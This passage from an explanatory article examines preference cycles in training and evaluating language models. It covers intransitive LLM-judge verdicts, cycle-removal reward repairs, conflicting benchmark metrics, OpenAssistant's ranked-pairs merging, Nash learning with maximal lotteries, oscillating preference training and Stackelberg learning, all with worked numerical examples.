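The first two rows describe the same verdicts. A document with many outputs contains many triples, and one cyclic triple is enough to count the whole document as cyclic. With ten outputs there are 120 triples, and if each triple had an independent 1 per cent chance of being cyclic, 70 per cent of documents would have at least one cycle. Real cycles cluster in certain documents, and in the worst one 30.4 per cent of one judge's triples were cyclic, while the median document had none.

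*LFQA-HP-1M* treats a triple as untestable if the judge picks B over both A and C, because neither verdict on A and C could then complete a cycle. Leaving out these triples raises the cycle rate, to about 1.5 times the rate among all triples if each response is equally likely to be the best of the three.

Ties explain most of the 68 per cent. If Qwen2.5-Max changed its verdict when the two responses swapped places, Yu and colleagues recorded a tie and treated it as a link in both directions. Suppose A beats B, and C ties with both. All three responses then count as non-transitive, because a chain leads from B through C back to A. Yet their Copeland scores all differ (1.5 for A, 1 for C and 0.5 for B), and there is no Condorcet cycle. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that 85 to 90 per cent of judges' transitivity violations involve ties, which would make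 strict cycles a small minority.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues ignore tied verdicts when they look for cycles. They tried several instructions on one judge, Qwen3-32B. The cycle rate was 6.7 per cent with an instruction that favoured clear winners and 2.3 per cent with one that told the judge to answer "tie" whenever in doubt, but accuracy fell from 85.7 to 76.8 per cent. A lower cycle rate does not necessarily mean fewer tied scores, because a judge that called every pair a tie would have a cycle rate of zero and give all the responses the same Copeland score.

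Each of their test prompts has one response that the data set marks as best and three that it rejects. A judge can prefer the best response to all three rejected ones and still form a cycle among those three, so some of the cycles counted do not tie first place.

### Removing the verdicts that form cycles

Liu, Zhang and colleagues propose removing cycles from a judge's verdicts before using them as rewards. Their method first ranks the responses, placing those with no losses at the front and those with no wins at the back. When there are neither, it ranks the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses next and continues with the rest. It then removes every verdict in which a lower-ranked response beats a higher-ranked one, and sets each response's reward to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

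The rankings ABCD, BCDA and CDAB produce a four-response tournament in which the Copeland scores tie B with C and A with D. The verdict "A over B" belongs to both cycles of three (A, B, C and A, B, D), so removing it breaks both. The remaining verdicts give the order BCDA, with rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2. This repair uses information that the Copeland scores leave out. But B and C start with the same surplus of wins over losses, and if the method places C first, it has to remove two verdicts and returns a different order.

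In a plain cycle of three, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all the responses start with a surplus of zero. The method must therefore choose arbitrarily which one to start with, and that choice breaks the tie and determines the rewards. If it starts with A, it drops "C over A" and the rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. If it starts with B, then B comes first and A last.

The argument for the repair assumes that the responses have a true order and that cycles come from random errors. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses and a judge that is right 70 to 90 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of the removed verdicts were errors, compared with 20 per cent of all verdicts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove valid preferences when a cycle is genuine. In the four-response example, the raters did prefer A to B, by 2 to 1.

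A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on 1,000 user prompts with a larger Qwen model as judge, scored 52.9 per cent on the Arena-Hard benchmark with repaired rewards and 51.6 per cent with each response's plain win rate as its reward. Both figures are averages of five runs that varied by about a point. Removing random verdicts until no cycle remained also gave 51.6 per cent.

Noise or the treatment of tied verdicts could account for much of the 1.3-point gain. The paper also tested HodgeRank, a least-squares method, which scored 52.5 per cent and finished 0.9 points apart from win rates, even though the two methods are equivalent when no verdict is a tie. In that case, HodgeRank scores each response as its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of responses, which is the same as using win rates after the rescaling that training applies to rewards.

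Yu and colleagues use a similar repair to clean the labels used to train a smaller judge. They rank the responses within each cyclic group by number of wins, counting a tie as a win for both sides, as in Llull's version of Copeland's rule. They then keep only the labels that agree with this ranking, about 80 per cent of the total. When three responses form a cycle without ties, each has one win, so the method records three ties instead of choosing an order.

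Training the judge on the cleaned labels lowered the share of responses in cyclic groups from 64.3 to 50.5 per cent, but its agreement with human raters rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

### Benchmark metrics as voters

Cycles can also arise when metrics take the place of human voters. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses results from HELM, a public evaluation suite, for 23 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. Each metric, such as accuracy or running time, ranks the models and counts as one vote on every pair. On formal logic, the rankings from three metrics form the standard cycle.

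| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, which forms a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

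That figure comes from a search of up to 30,800 combinations per subject, since six metrics can form 20 groups of three and the 22 models with complete results can form 1,540. If the combinations were independent, a 1 in 14,000 chance of a cycle in each would be enough to produce cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Even the rate in the election surveys, 0.06 per cent of triples, would produce about 19 cycles per subject. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a given set of metrics and models will have a cycle.

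Gordienko and colleagues also tested fixed sets of three to nine models without searching for cycles. The next table gives the percentage of tests in which three metrics produced a cycle.

| Metrics | Tests with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Three measures of accuracy | 0.00 |
| Two measures of accuracy, one of efficiency | 0.06 |
| One measure of accuracy, two of efficiency | 19.16 |

The measures of accuracy differ only in details such as whether extra text after the answer is allowed, so they rank the models almost identically. If two of the three rankings being combined use these measures, the majority order follows accuracy. Cycles become common when the three rankings are based on accuracy, time and length. Combining these left 16 per cent of the tests without a Condorcet winner, compared with about 11 per cent expected from three random rankings of sets of the same sizes.

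Conflicting metrics can produce cycles more often than random voters do, and far more often than a real electorate does. A cycle in an electorate requires large groups of voters with rotated rankings (A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B), but with three metrics, one metric for each ranking is enough. Metrics also tend to conflict because larger models are usually more accurate but slower, whereas voters mostly share a left–right scale.

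Majority voting also gives each metric a full vote, however small the difference between models. On formal logic, GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on length by 0.17 bytes. Changing the running times by up to 5 per cent could alter the ranking in 19 per cent of the tests of accuracy, time and length that had no cycle.

The choice of metrics matters on other benchmarks too. Gordienko and colleagues compared seven classifiers by accuracy, training time and test time on OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Half of the 80 data sets had no consistent majority order, and 24 per cent had no Condorcet winner, the same share as for three random rankings of seven options. On another collection, PMLB, they used accuracy and two measures of robustness, which are more closely related to one another. Only 3 of those 63 data sets had no Condorcet winner.

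## Resolving a cycle: OpenAssistant's merged rankings and Nash learning

The three responses in a cycle have equal Copeland scores, but the majorities usually differ in size, and other rules use those sizes to resolve the cycle. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that built an open chatbot in 2023, dropped the weakest majorities to get a single ranking. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method from Google DeepMind, uses all the majorities and has the model pick a response at random.

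### One cycle under four rules

Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 55 per cent prefer C to A. Raters with consistent rankings can produce these figures. For example, 45 per cent may rank the responses ABC, 25 per cent CAB, 15 per cent BCA and 15 per cent CBA.

| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland (contests won) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Three-way tie |
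| Borda (average support) | 57.5% | 45% | 47.5% | A, C, B |
| Ranked pairs | First | Second | Third | A, B, C |
| Maximal lottery (probability) | 2/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 | A random choice |

The Borda scores are (70 + 45)/2 for A, (30 + 60)/2 for B and (55 + 40)/2 for C. The resulting order, ACB, contradicts two of the three majorities.

Ranked pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts A over B (70 per cent) and B over C (60 per cent), then skips C over A (55 per cent). The resulting order, ABC, contradicts only the narrowest majority. Kemeny's rule, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest individual votes, gives the same result.

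A maximal lottery assigns each response a probability, chosen so that no rival response is preferred to the lottery's pick more than half the time on average. Write a, b and c for the three probabilities. The margins, each the winner's share minus the loser's, are 0.4 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. The lottery must break even against each response:

- against A: 0.1c − 0.4b = 0, so c = 4b
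- against B: 0.4a − 0.2c = 0, so c = 2a
- against C: 0.2b − 0.1a = 0, so a = 2b.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, a is 2/7, b is 1/7 and c is 4/7. In any cycle of three, a response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C has the highest probability because only B beats it, and B loses so heavily to A that the lottery rarely picks B.

### How OpenAssistant merged its rankings

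More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged the conversations in OpenAssistant's data set. Some wrote the assistant's replies, and others ranked the replies to a message in order of preference. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) explain in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that individual preferences varied too much for one person's ranking to be reliable. They therefore merged several rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, measuring each majority by the number of rankings that agreed with it.

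The published settings required three rankings for each set of replies and allowed at most two replies to a message. Two replies cannot form a cycle. The settings changed during the project, so some sets may have been larger, but Kilcher and colleagues do not report how many contained a cycle.

The project released the merged rank of every assistant reply. It also trained reward models on these ranks, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT, and used the rewards to train chatbots. One version of the chatbot learned only from the top-ranked conversations.

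Reward training had mixed results. A 30-billion-parameter model's score on a chatbot rating scale rose from 979 to 1,068, but its score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because volunteers had ranked replies written by people, not by the model. They did not compare ranked pairs with any other way of merging rankings, so these scores are not evidence for or against ranked pairs.

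### What margins add, and what they cost

With a large panel, two majorities are rarely the same size, so ranked pairs can usually order responses that Copeland ties. If 101 raters are drawn at random from the population in the example, the majorities for B over C and C over A are equal only about 4 per cent of the time.

With three or five raters, a cycle of three replies always leaves at least two majorities tied for weakest, so something other than the votes must decide which one to drop. With three raters, every majority in the cycle is 2 to 1. With five, each majority needs at least three votes, but each rater's ranking can support at most two of the three majorities. That allows at most ten supporting votes, split either 3-3-3 or 4-3-3. The smallest panel that can have a single weakest majority is seven, with votes of 5-5-4. At OpenAssistant's published setting of three rankings, ranked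 pairs would therefore have had no advantage over Copeland on a three-reply cycle.

Ranked pairs also handles exact copies better. Under Copeland's rule, copying C gives B an extra win and puts B first. Under ranked pairs, A still beats B by 70 per cent, B still beats both versions of C by 60 per cent, and A still comes first.

The drawback is that a small difference between two majorities can decide the whole order. Suppose 20 raters hold the rankings in the example, so that the votes are 14 to 6 for A over B, 12 to 8 for B over C, and 11 to 9 for C over A. One rater then changes their ranking from ABC to CAB. B's lead over C shrinks to 11 to 9, and C's lead over A grows to 12 to 8. Ranked pairs now drops B's win over C instead of C's win over A, and the merged order changes from ABC to CAB.

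Sampling error can do the same. In random panels of 101 raters from this population, C's majority over A is larger than B's majority over C about 27 per cent of the time, which puts C first. With 1,001 raters, this still happens about 4 per cent of the time.

A reward model trained on the merged order gets the labels A over B, B over C and A over C, the same as if every rater had ranked the responses ABC. These labels contain no information about how close the contest was. With the small penalty on large rewards used earlier (λ = 0.1), the fitted model gives A a 97 per cent chance of being preferred to C, although 55 per cent of the raters prefer C to A. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to the individual votes also puts A ahead of C, but at only 57 per cent.

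### Nash learning as a game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a preference model instead of giving each response a score. The model takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a random person prefers the first. Because it compares responses in pairs, it can represent a cycle. It also depends less than a reward model on which responses were in the training data, since a reward model implicitly compares each response with those.

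The rest of the method is a game between two policies (language models that each answer the same prompt). A policy's payoff is the chance that a random person prefers its answer to the other's. The aim is a policy that does as well as possible against its worst opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

When both players use such a policy, they are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing policy. A policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent.

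The next table shows the payoffs in the 70-60-55 example.

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 70% | 45% | 45% |
| Always B | 30% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Always C | 55% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| A 2/7, B 1/7, C 4/7 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Most people prefer some rival to any single answer. Only the mixture, which is the maximal lottery, avoids this. The Nash solution and the maximal lottery coincide because subtracting one half from every payoff gives a game based on majority margins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves the equivalence for language models and extends it to raters who are indifferent between two responses, provided they then choose at random. Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed them in 1984. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics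 on Networks* (2026) notes that machine learning researchers also call the solution the von Neumann winner.

### When the solution is a single response

Liu and colleagues prove that, if the raters never split evenly between two responses, the Nash equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner.

If W is a Condorcet winner, a policy that always answers W wins more than half the time against any policy that sometimes answers something else. Those other policies can all be beaten, so always answering W is the only equilibrium. Conversely, suppose always answering Y is an equilibrium. No majority can prefer another response Z to Y, because always answering Z would then beat always answering Y. Y must therefore beat every other response.

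Cycles below a Condorcet winner therefore have no effect on the solution. When there is no Condorcet winner, the mixture contains at least three responses. If it contained only two, one of them, X, would beat the other, Y. Always answering X would then tie when the mixture gives X and win when it gives Y, so it would beat the mixture overall.

The theorem describes training without a penalty for moving away from the base policy. In practice, developers include one, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) recalls that the game then has a unique equilibrium. It satisfies

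probability of a response ∝ base probability × exp(share preferring it to the policy's own answers / τ),

where a larger τ means a stronger penalty. If the base policy gives A, B and C equal chances and τ is 0.01, the equilibrium probabilities are about 33, 13 and 54 per cent, close to the maximal lottery. At 0.1 they are 44, 21 and 35 per cent, so A is now the most likely answer instead of C. A model trained this way can thus mix its answers in different proportions from the lottery, and it will sometimes give other answers even when a Condorcet winner exists.

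### The case for a random answer

The main argument for Nash learning is that a cycle reflects real disagreement, which the model's output should show. Halpern and colleagues point out that any method that picks a single response must break the cycle somewhere, whereas a maximal lottery records the disagreement in its probabilities. Under Copeland RLHF, the base policy breaks the tie.

Munos and colleagues illustrate the argument with three responses and three types of people. Each type cares about only one pair of responses, a different pair for each type, and together their preferences form a cycle. If the types are equally common, the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. If one type's share falls to 30.3 per cent and the others rise to 34.8 per cent each, the probabilities of the responses become 30.3, 34.8 and 34.8 per cent. A policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward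 would instead give the same response every time, and a small change in the shares could switch it to another.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tested the contrast on Google's Gemma 2, a small language model with two billion parameters. The researchers simulated 2,048 comparisons of red, green and blue by people whose preferences formed a symmetric cycle. The model named each colour about a third of the time after training by a method related to Nash learning, but always named green after ordinary reward training. This shows that training can reach the lottery when there are only three one-word answers.

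Maximal lotteries also have a guarantee about average satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues consider raters who have hidden rewards on a common scale and whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. When the choices follow the rewards closely, no rule that uses only anonymous pairwise choices has a better worst case than the maximal lottery, apart from small terms.

### Objections to the lottery

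A lottery that no alternative beats can still give many people an answer they dislike. In the example, 45 per cent of people rank the responses ABC, 25 per cent CAB, 15 per cent BCA and 15 per cent CBA. The results for a random user are as follows.

| Policy | User gets their first choice | User gets their last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 38% | 38% |
| Always A | 45% | 30% |

Always answering A would give more people their favourite, and fewer their least favourite, than the lottery does. The lottery's only advantage is that no alternative is preferred to it more than half the time, whereas 55 per cent of people prefer C to A. The lottery may also give conflicting answers to someone who asks the same question twice. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, call this randomness undesirable where users need consistent answers.

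The probabilities also don't match the size of each group. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two responses. If slightly more than half the raters prefer the first, Nash learning without a penalty always gives the first, even though nearly half prefer the second. A tiny shift in opinion would then reverse the outcome.

A cycle does not produce proportional results either. Many different populations could produce the pairwise majorities in the example, but those majorities limit how many people can rank each response first. For instance, only 40 per cent of people prefer C to B, so at most 40 per cent can rank C first.

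| Response | Possible share of people who rank it first | Lottery probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30–45% | 29% |
| B | 15–30% | 14% |
| C | 25–40% | 57% |

All three probabilities lie outside the possible range. There is a range because different populations can produce the same pairwise data. Kim and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always match the first-choice shares exactly using that data alone. Their method infers which shares are possible and chooses a policy that gives every group at least some representation. A developer can adjust the method to favour the Condorcet winner more strongly.

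Kim and colleagues also list a failure of monotonicity, the requirement that a response should not lose probability when raters move it up. In the example, suppose 10 per cent of the population change their ranking from CBA to CAB. A's majority over B rises from 70 to 80 per cent, and the other majorities stay the same. The margin between A and B grows from 0.4 to 0.6, which raises C's probability from 57 to 67 per cent and lowers A's from 29 to 22 per cent, even though A gained support.

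A narrow majority can matter as much here as in ranked pairs. If C's majority over A shrinks from 55 to 50.1 per cent, A's probability rises gradually to 33 per cent. If C's share then falls to 49.9 per cent, A beats both rivals and its probability jumps to 100 per cent. The probabilities therefore respond smoothly to changing opinion, as Munos and colleagues describe, only while no majority in the cycle reverses.

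Halpern and colleagues warn that adding even an almost perfect copy of a response can cause a similar jump in the lottery, although an exact copy only shares the original's probability. Suppose 50.5 per cent of raters prefer A to B, so the lottery always picks A. Now add B′, a slightly reworded B, and suppose that 50.5 per cent prefer B′ to A and 50.5 per cent prefer B to B′. The three responses form a cycle with equal margins, so A's probability drops from 100 to 33 per cent.

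Pooled preferences can also hide groups of users. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, apply the lotteries to choosing among whole language models. They find that the lotteries can favour models that do very badly on particular tasks or for particular groups. They instead propose choosing the lottery with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible changes in the mix of raters. This lottery performs somewhat worse on the original mix but protects against changes to it.

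### Training that goes round in circles

Finding the right mixture is also a practical problem. Developers often do preference training in rounds, using the latest model to write the responses that raters compare next. Chen, He and colleagues (February 2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that such training can oscillate forever when preferences form a cycle.

They study Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which trains a model directly on comparisons without a reward model. In each round, the update is

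new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(β × share preferring the response to a sampled one).

Two settings determine how much each round depends on the one before. The setting α controls how closely the reference follows the latest model instead of a fixed one, and λ is the share of sampled responses that come from the latest model.

Consider a symmetric cycle in which each response wins with a share of 1/2 + a. The balanced policy, with a third for each response, is a fixed point of the training. Near it, one round rotates any small deviation and multiplies its size by the square root of

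α² + a²β²λ²/3.

If this quantity is above 1, deviations grow and training never settles at the balanced policy. With two-thirds majorities (a = 1/6) and a fixed reference (α = 0), that happens when βλ exceeds about 10.4. With α = 0.9, the threshold is about 4.5. If the reference is always the latest model (α = 1), the balanced policy is unstable however small the updates are.

The 70-60-55 cycle behaves similarly. The next table shows the update with α = λ = 1, β = 10 and equal starting probabilities.

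| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 66% | 3% | 30% |
| 11 | 5% | 2% | 93% |
| 17 | 7% | 77% | 15% |
| 20 | 92% | 5% | 2% |

A gains first because it has the highest average support. Once A is common, C does well because most people prefer it to A. B then does well against C, and A against B. The model would nearly always answer C if a developer stopped after round 11, but A if they stopped after round 20.

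Chen and colleagues also prove that training converges for any set of preferences if α and βλ are small enough. For the symmetric two-thirds cycle with α at 0, their condition guarantees convergence when βλ is below about 6.9. In practice, this means keeping a fixed reference model, mixing in responses from older models and making smaller updates. They report the same kinds of failure for Direct Preference Optimization, a more widely used relative of IPO.

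The researchers tested the update on 118 four-response cycles derived from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Oscillations were larger on average when the update depended more on the latest model, though their size varied widely between cycles. The researchers picked one rating criterion at random for each pair of responses, so these cycles, like those built from UltraFeedback, don't show how often raters produce cycles. They applied the update to tables of probabilities and did not train a language model.

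Munos and colleagues designed their algorithm, Nash-MD, to avoid this problem. At each step, the current model competes against a blend of itself and the initial model. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium with the penalty, provided the policy stores a separate probability for every response. With many older methods for such games, only the average of all past policies converges, and keeping every past version of a large language model would take too much memory. Their proof does not cover language models, whose response probabilities all depend on shared parameters.

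### A leader and a follower

In December 2025, Pásztor and colleagues proposed a Stackelberg game, in which the players take turns. A leader answers the prompt, and a follower reads that answer before trying to give one that people will prefer. The leader tries to choose an answer that will compare well with the follower's reply.

Without a penalty for leaving the base policy, neither player needs to randomise. In the example, the follower replies to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. Against these replies, A gets 45 per cent support, B 30 per cent and C 40 per cent. The leader therefore resolves the cycle by always choosing A, the response whose worst defeat is narrowest.

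The follower is meant for users who can ask for another answer. Training reflects the preferences of a whole population, which may differ from those of an individual user. If a user rejects A, the follower offers C, and if the user rejects C, it offers B. The table shows how many people in the example population would see their favourite.

| Answers seen | Leader, then follower | Independent draws from the Nash policy |
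|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 38% |
| 2 | 85% | 59% |
| 3 | 100% | 71% |

Independent draws do worse because they often repeat an answer. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) also finds that drawing more answers from the Nash policy does not guarantee that every user will eventually be satisfied. If 51 per cent of people prefer one response to each of the others, the Nash policy without a penalty gives that response every time. The follower's best reply to a Condorcet winner is also the same response, so a user in the minority gains nothing from it.

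In a cycle, the follower's replies also never arrive at a best answer. Most people prefer C to A, B to C, and A to B, so a follower that starts from A returns to A on its third reply. For the 45 per cent who rank the responses ABC, the first reply replaces their favourite with their least favourite. The follower helps these users only if they can keep the earlier answer.

Pásztor and colleagues trained one small Qwen model to act as both leader and follower, and instructed it to improve the previous answer when it was the follower. They used a preference model built from human ratings both to train the model and to judge the results. The leader won 50.3 per cent of comparisons against a model trained by Nash-MD. The follower won 59.4 per cent against the Nash-MD model and 60.5 per cent against its own leader. These wins don't show that the method resolved any cycles, because a second attempt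 that can draw on a first draft may be better for unrelated reasons.

In a larger test with an eight-billion-parameter model, the follower's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.6 per cent, compared with 35.0 for the leader. But the follower scored lower on a test of following precise formatting and content instructions, with 61.9 per cent against the leader's 71.7. Pásztor and colleagues note that the method, like Nash learning, needs a preference model that represents people well. The follower also gets no information about why the user rejected the previous answer.
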